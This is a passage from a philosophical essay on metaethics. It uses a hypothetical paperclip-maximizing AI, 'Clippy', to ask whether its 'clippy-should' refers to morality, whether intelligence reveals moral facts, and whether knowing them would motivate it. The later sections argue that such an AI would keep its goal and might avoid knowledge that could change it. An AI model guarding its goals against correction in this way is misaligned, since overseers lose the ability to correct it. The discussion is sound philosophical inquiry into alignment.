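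A paperclip maximizer may not need a counterpart to "right". Humans have many conflicting aims, so it helps to have a word for the option that wins overall. A mother may know that one job pays more and another would let her collect her son from school, but she still has to decide which to take. Once the maximizer knows which act yields the most paperclips, it has nothing left to weigh. It might need a separate word for its conclusions if it sometimes failed to act on them and had to correct itself, but a well-built maximizer would rarely fail in this way.

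So the example as usually told doesn't guarantee that clippy-should has the same role as "should". We can stipulate a Clippy that deliberates as humans do, and Wedgwood's theory might then apply to it. But this Clippy is more like us than the original, so our sense that the original isn't talking about what should be done may not carry over.

### Eklund on choosing between two words

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund asked what follows if a word's practical role, meaning its part in deciding what to do, does not fix what the word refers to. Two communities could then use words with exactly the same role to refer to different acts. If we knew this, it would seem natural to ask which word we should use to guide our lives.

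This question is hard to ask without using one of the two words. As in the argument over how to use "right", the human would ask which word *should* settle what happens to the steel, and a deliberating Clippy would ask which word *clippy-should* settle it. Each can correctly answer in favor of its own word, and neither learns anything that would make it reconsider.

Asking which word is *really* the one to live by doesn't help, because Clippy has its own counterpart of "really". Suppose the two speakers invent a new word, "zould", to ask the question neutrally. If "zould" refers to the same acts as "should" or as clippy-should, it isn't neutral, and if it refers to other acts, it only adds a third option.

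People can choose between most other pairs of words without this difficulty. An engineer choosing between inches and centimeters can ask which unit will cause fewer mistakes, and can answer without first picking a unit. Someone choosing between words for what to do seems to have no such independent question to ask.

One might conclude that there is no further question. The human can then keep asking what should be done and getting the same answer as before, and Clippy can do the same with clippy-should. Many people will be satisfied with this, but it will disappoint those who hold what Eklund called ardent realism, the view that reality itself favors some ways of acting over others. Nothing in reality would favor acting on "should" over acting on clippy-should. Alternatively, there may be a further question that nobody can put into words. Ardent realism could then still be true, but it is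 hard to see how anyone could investigate such a question or even know that it existed.

The problem disappears if practical role fixes reference, because two words with the same role must then refer to the same thing. This gives ardent realists a strong motive to accept a theory like Wedgwood's, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true, and the objection about Ana's coin remains.

### Properties that attract words

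The second theory began with a puzzle about ordinary words. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, we can call a thing "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. If someone has examined five hundred emeralds and found them all green, then all five hundred are also grue. So why does "green", as people have used it so far, refer to being green and not to being grue?

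David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others and that natural properties are easier to refer to, an idea philosophers call reference magnetism. Being green is more natural than being grue, so if a word's use fits both equally well, the word refers to being green. A word can even refer to a more natural property that fits its use slightly worse, which would help explain how people can misapply a word and still refer to what chemists or biologists later describe.

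Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson proposed in 2016 that reference magnetism can solve the Moral Twin Earth problem. If rightness is a natural property in the relevant sense, people on both planets could refer to it even though the two groups use the word "right" differently. A realist has to show that "right" does refer to the same property on both planets. The realist also has to show that this follows from a theory of reference we already need for words like "green", since a rule invented just for moral words would only restate the conclusion.

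Some arithmetic can illustrate how both words might end up referring to a natural property, although real theories of reference don't use numbers. Let a property's fit be the percentage of a word's uses that would be true if the word referred to that property, and subtract 20 points if the property isn't natural. Suppose rightness is natural, but the property that best matches each group's use of its word isn't.

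| Speakers | Best-matching property | Rightness |
|---|---|---|
| Earthlings | 95 − 20 = 75 | 90 |
| Twin Earthlings | 95 − 20 = 75 | 85 |
| Clippy | 100 − 20 = 80 | 10 |

People on both planets use "right" to refer to rightness, so they disagree about the doctor's lie and at least one side is wrong. Clippy's word refers to yielding the most paperclips, because what it applies to rarely coincides with what is right.

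To make Clippy's word refer to rightness, we would have to penalize unnatural properties by more than 90 points. A penalty that large would also make many words that have nothing to do with morality refer to rightness. For example, if 30 of every 100 things that people call "fashionable" happen to be right, a 91-point penalty would leave fashion with at most 9 points and rightness with 30, so "fashionable" would refer to rightness.

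A realist could answer that rightness attracts only words with a certain practical role. This would exclude "fashionable", but the role would then largely determine which words refer to rightness, and we would again need to know whether Clippy's word has it. Clippy's word might instead refer to a different natural property. "Whatever best serves the agent's own goals" fits everything a well-informed Clippy does, and it is arguably more natural than any property involving paperclips.

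People can deliberately refer to an unnatural property even when there is a strong reference magnet. Goodman defined "grue", and philosophers have since used the word to talk about being grue. Clippy could similarly announce that by "clippy-should" it means "yields the most paperclips". Magnetism matters most for words nobody has defined, which include "right" but may not include Clippy's word.

It is also unclear why rightness should count as natural. The usual examples of natural properties, such as mass and electric charge, come from physics. On Yudkowsky's account, a full description of what is right might fill a library, which would make rightness extremely unnatural. A magnetist therefore needs either a very different account of rightness or a test for being natural that doesn't depend on having a short description in physics.

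### Interpreting Clippy as reasonable

In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams explains why different people's moral words might refer to the same thing. His explanation starts from how we should work out what somebody believes and wants, rather than from natural properties. On his view, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes best sense of how they are disposed to act, given what they have experienced.

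Williams thinks a correct interpretation should make a person's beliefs and desires consistent and also represent the person, as far as possible, as responding to good reasons. Consistency isn't enough, because we could interpret you as having no opinions about, or concern for, anything outside your immediate surroundings, and your actions would still make sense. We could also interpret somebody as wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake. The requirement about good reasons favors the ordinary view that someone who has seen many green emeralds expects the next one to be green, not grue.

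He applies the theory to a version of Moral Twin Earth. People in Utilitas blame anyone who fails to bring about as much pleasure as possible, while people in Kantopia blame anyone who acts in a way they could not will as a general law. In both places, judging that an act is "wrong" leads people to blame whoever did it, unless they think that person had an excuse.

Suppose the Kantopians have the correct moral theory. We could interpret the Utilitans' word as "fails to maximize pleasure". Most of their judgments would then be true, but they would be blaming people for something that isn't a good reason to blame anyone. Or we could interpret it as "wrong". They would then have many false beliefs about which acts are wrong, but they would at least blame people for what they took to be wrong. If we think the second interpretation makes them more reasonable, their word refers to the same thing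 as the Kantopians' word. Williams says the argument doesn't depend on his choice of moral theory. He also accepts that someone who thinks the two words refer to different things could treat the argument as an objection to his theory of interpretation.

Clippy has no use for blame as such, so this version of the argument doesn't apply to it. But Williams invites readers to replace blame with a role in deciding what to do. We can then ask which interpretation of Clippy's word makes Clippy more reasonable. If the word means "yields the most paperclips", all its beliefs about the steel are true, but it has a basic desire like the desire for a saucer of mud. If the word means "should be done", Clippy acts sensibly on its opinion about what should be done, but nothing supports that opinion.

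The second interpretation seems less charitable for Clippy than for the Utilitans. Pleasure matters, so we can easily understand how someone might come to think that nothing else does. We can't explain a belief that only paperclips matter in the same way. It also seems unreasonable for an agent that knows so much to believe that the patients don't matter at all. An interpreter who has to attribute either a strange desire or an equally strange belief to Clippy could reasonably choose the desire, and clippy-should would then refer to something different from "should".

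The theory also starts from what agents have reason to do. If Clippy's reasons depend on its goals, it is already responding well to those reasons, and the interpreter has no mistake to explain.

### Whether intelligence would reveal the moral facts

Suppose one of these theories succeeds and the two words refer to the same property, but Clippy is wrong about which acts have it. Clippy may know everything about how humans use "should" without noticing its mistake, just as people understood the word "water" for centuries without knowing that water is H2O. It could accept that the steel should go into ambulances, deny that the steel clippy-should go there, and not realize that these beliefs conflict.

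Some moral realists expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to discover moral truths. They argue that Clippy would need to know a great deal of mathematics to get control of the world's steel. It would also know that some things, such as a married bachelor, are impossible and not just unusual. It can't discover these truths by looking at physical objects, so it must have some other way of learning them. These realists see no reason why it couldn't discover moral truths too.

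The comparison answers the objection that moral facts can't be discovered because we can't see or touch them. It gives less support to the claim that Clippy would discover them. Clippy has a reason to learn calculus, because its bridges and wire mills fail if its calculations are wrong. Getting the moral facts wrong wouldn't reduce its paperclip output, so it might never look into them. Realists could reply that Clippy would investigate everything eventually, or that the facts are obvious to anyone who thinks clearly. The second reply is hard to defend, because careful people have disagreed about moral facts for so long.

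A comment on the forum post *If realism is false, nothing matters* uses the comparison with mathematics to argue the opposite. The assumptions behind human morality may be like Euclid's postulates, which seemed for centuries to be the only possible basis for geometry. One of them implies that through any point outside a line there is exactly one parallel to that line. Mathematicians later found that they could deny this without contradiction. If morality is similar, Clippy could know everything that follows from our assumptions and everything that follows from others, and still have no reason to prefer ours.

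A realist can point out that although different geometries are consistent, physicists can measure which one describes the space around us. There might likewise be a further fact about which moral assumptions are true. But physicists had light rays and clocks, and realists have not said what Clippy could use to discover such a moral fact. They could appeal to moral intuitions, but Clippy may have none, or may have intuitions only about paperclips.

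Realists sometimes add that language models already discuss morality as coherently as they discuss other subjects. This is good evidence that a machine can learn how humans use moral words, but weaker evidence that it has detected moral facts, since it could learn to discuss astrology just as coherently.

*General purpose intelligence*, a draft paper posted online, criticizes people who assume that a smart enough machine "would figure out the right morality" and that everything will then be fine. It defends Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says roughly that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The paper was meant to make people who reject the thesis give positive arguments for their view. This is a fair request, and the comparison with mathematics is an attempt to meet it. But people who accept the thesis also need an argument to claim that no moral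 fact could change an intelligent agent's goal, and the fact that we can imagine Clippy is a weak one.

### Whether knowing would move Clippy

Even if Clippy discovered that it should build ambulances, it might go on making paperclips. The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) considers two reasons for thinking that a vastly intelligent machine would have to be good. It might be impossible to have much intelligence without much capacity for moral reasoning, or the reverse. Or there might be objective moral facts and a necessary connection between judging that one should do something and having some motivation to do it. Philosophers call belief in this connection internalism.

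Dung rejects both arguments. He points out that giving up a goal usually makes it less likely to be achieved. If I want my football team to win, I have a reason not to become someone who might join the other side. Clippy has a similar reason to keep wanting paperclips, however good it becomes at moral reasoning.

This explains why Clippy would not *choose* to change its goal, but people often lose a desire without choosing to. Someone who loves veal may visit a farm and no longer want to eat it, even though they had hoped to go on enjoying it. If moral knowledge affected Clippy in this way, Clippy could lose its goal despite wanting to keep it, unless it avoided the knowledge. An intelligent Clippy might do so, as some people avoid visiting farms. Dung's argument therefore depends on the claim that moral knowledge doesn't remove desires in this way.

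To imagine ourselves in Clippy's position, suppose we discover that the steel should go into paperclips. We have checked the argument and understand everything about the matter, but we still see nothing attractive about five hundred million paperclips and would rather have the ambulances.

An externalist, who denies that moral judgments necessarily motivate, thinks we could discover that we should make paperclips and never care about making them. A very dutiful person might make them anyway without ever seeing the point. A realist who is also an internalist would say that we hadn't fully understood the discovery, because if we had, paperclips would have begun to appeal to us. This view is more comforting, and it fits the way people usually come to care about things as they understand them better. But it must explain how learning a fact unconnected to someone's existing aims could give them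 a new one. Someone who thinks that what we should do depends on what we would care about after full reflection can avoid both problems. On their view, we could not discover that we should make paperclips, but a fully reflective Clippy should make them.

An externalist can easily describe a Clippy that knows what it should do in the human sense and isn't moved. It is harder to say the same about clippy-should, since that word guides Clippy's choices by definition. We can see the difficulty by putting five claims together:

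1. "Should" and clippy-should refer to the same property.
2. Clippy should build ambulances, whatever it wants.
3. A sufficiently intelligent Clippy would discover this and express it by saying that it clippy-should build ambulances.
4. A rational Clippy that thinks it clippy-should build ambulances will try to build them.
5. Clippy can be perfectly rational and as intelligent as we like and still want only paperclips.

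The first four claims imply that Clippy would build ambulances if it were intelligent and rational enough, which conflicts with the fifth. Yudkowsky would reject the first claim. Realists who think Clippy is impossible would reject the fifth, which means predicting that any paperclip maximizer would stop being one if it became intelligent and rational enough.

A realist who accepts both shared reference and the possibility of Clippy is in a more awkward position. The fourth claim is hard to deny, because if it were false, clippy-should wouldn't guide a rational Clippy's choices. If the realist denies the second claim, Clippy may not have made a mistake about the steel. If the realist denies the third, Clippy has made a mistake that it wouldn't discover however intelligent it was. The human would then need some reason to think they aren't making the same kind of mistake about the ambulances.
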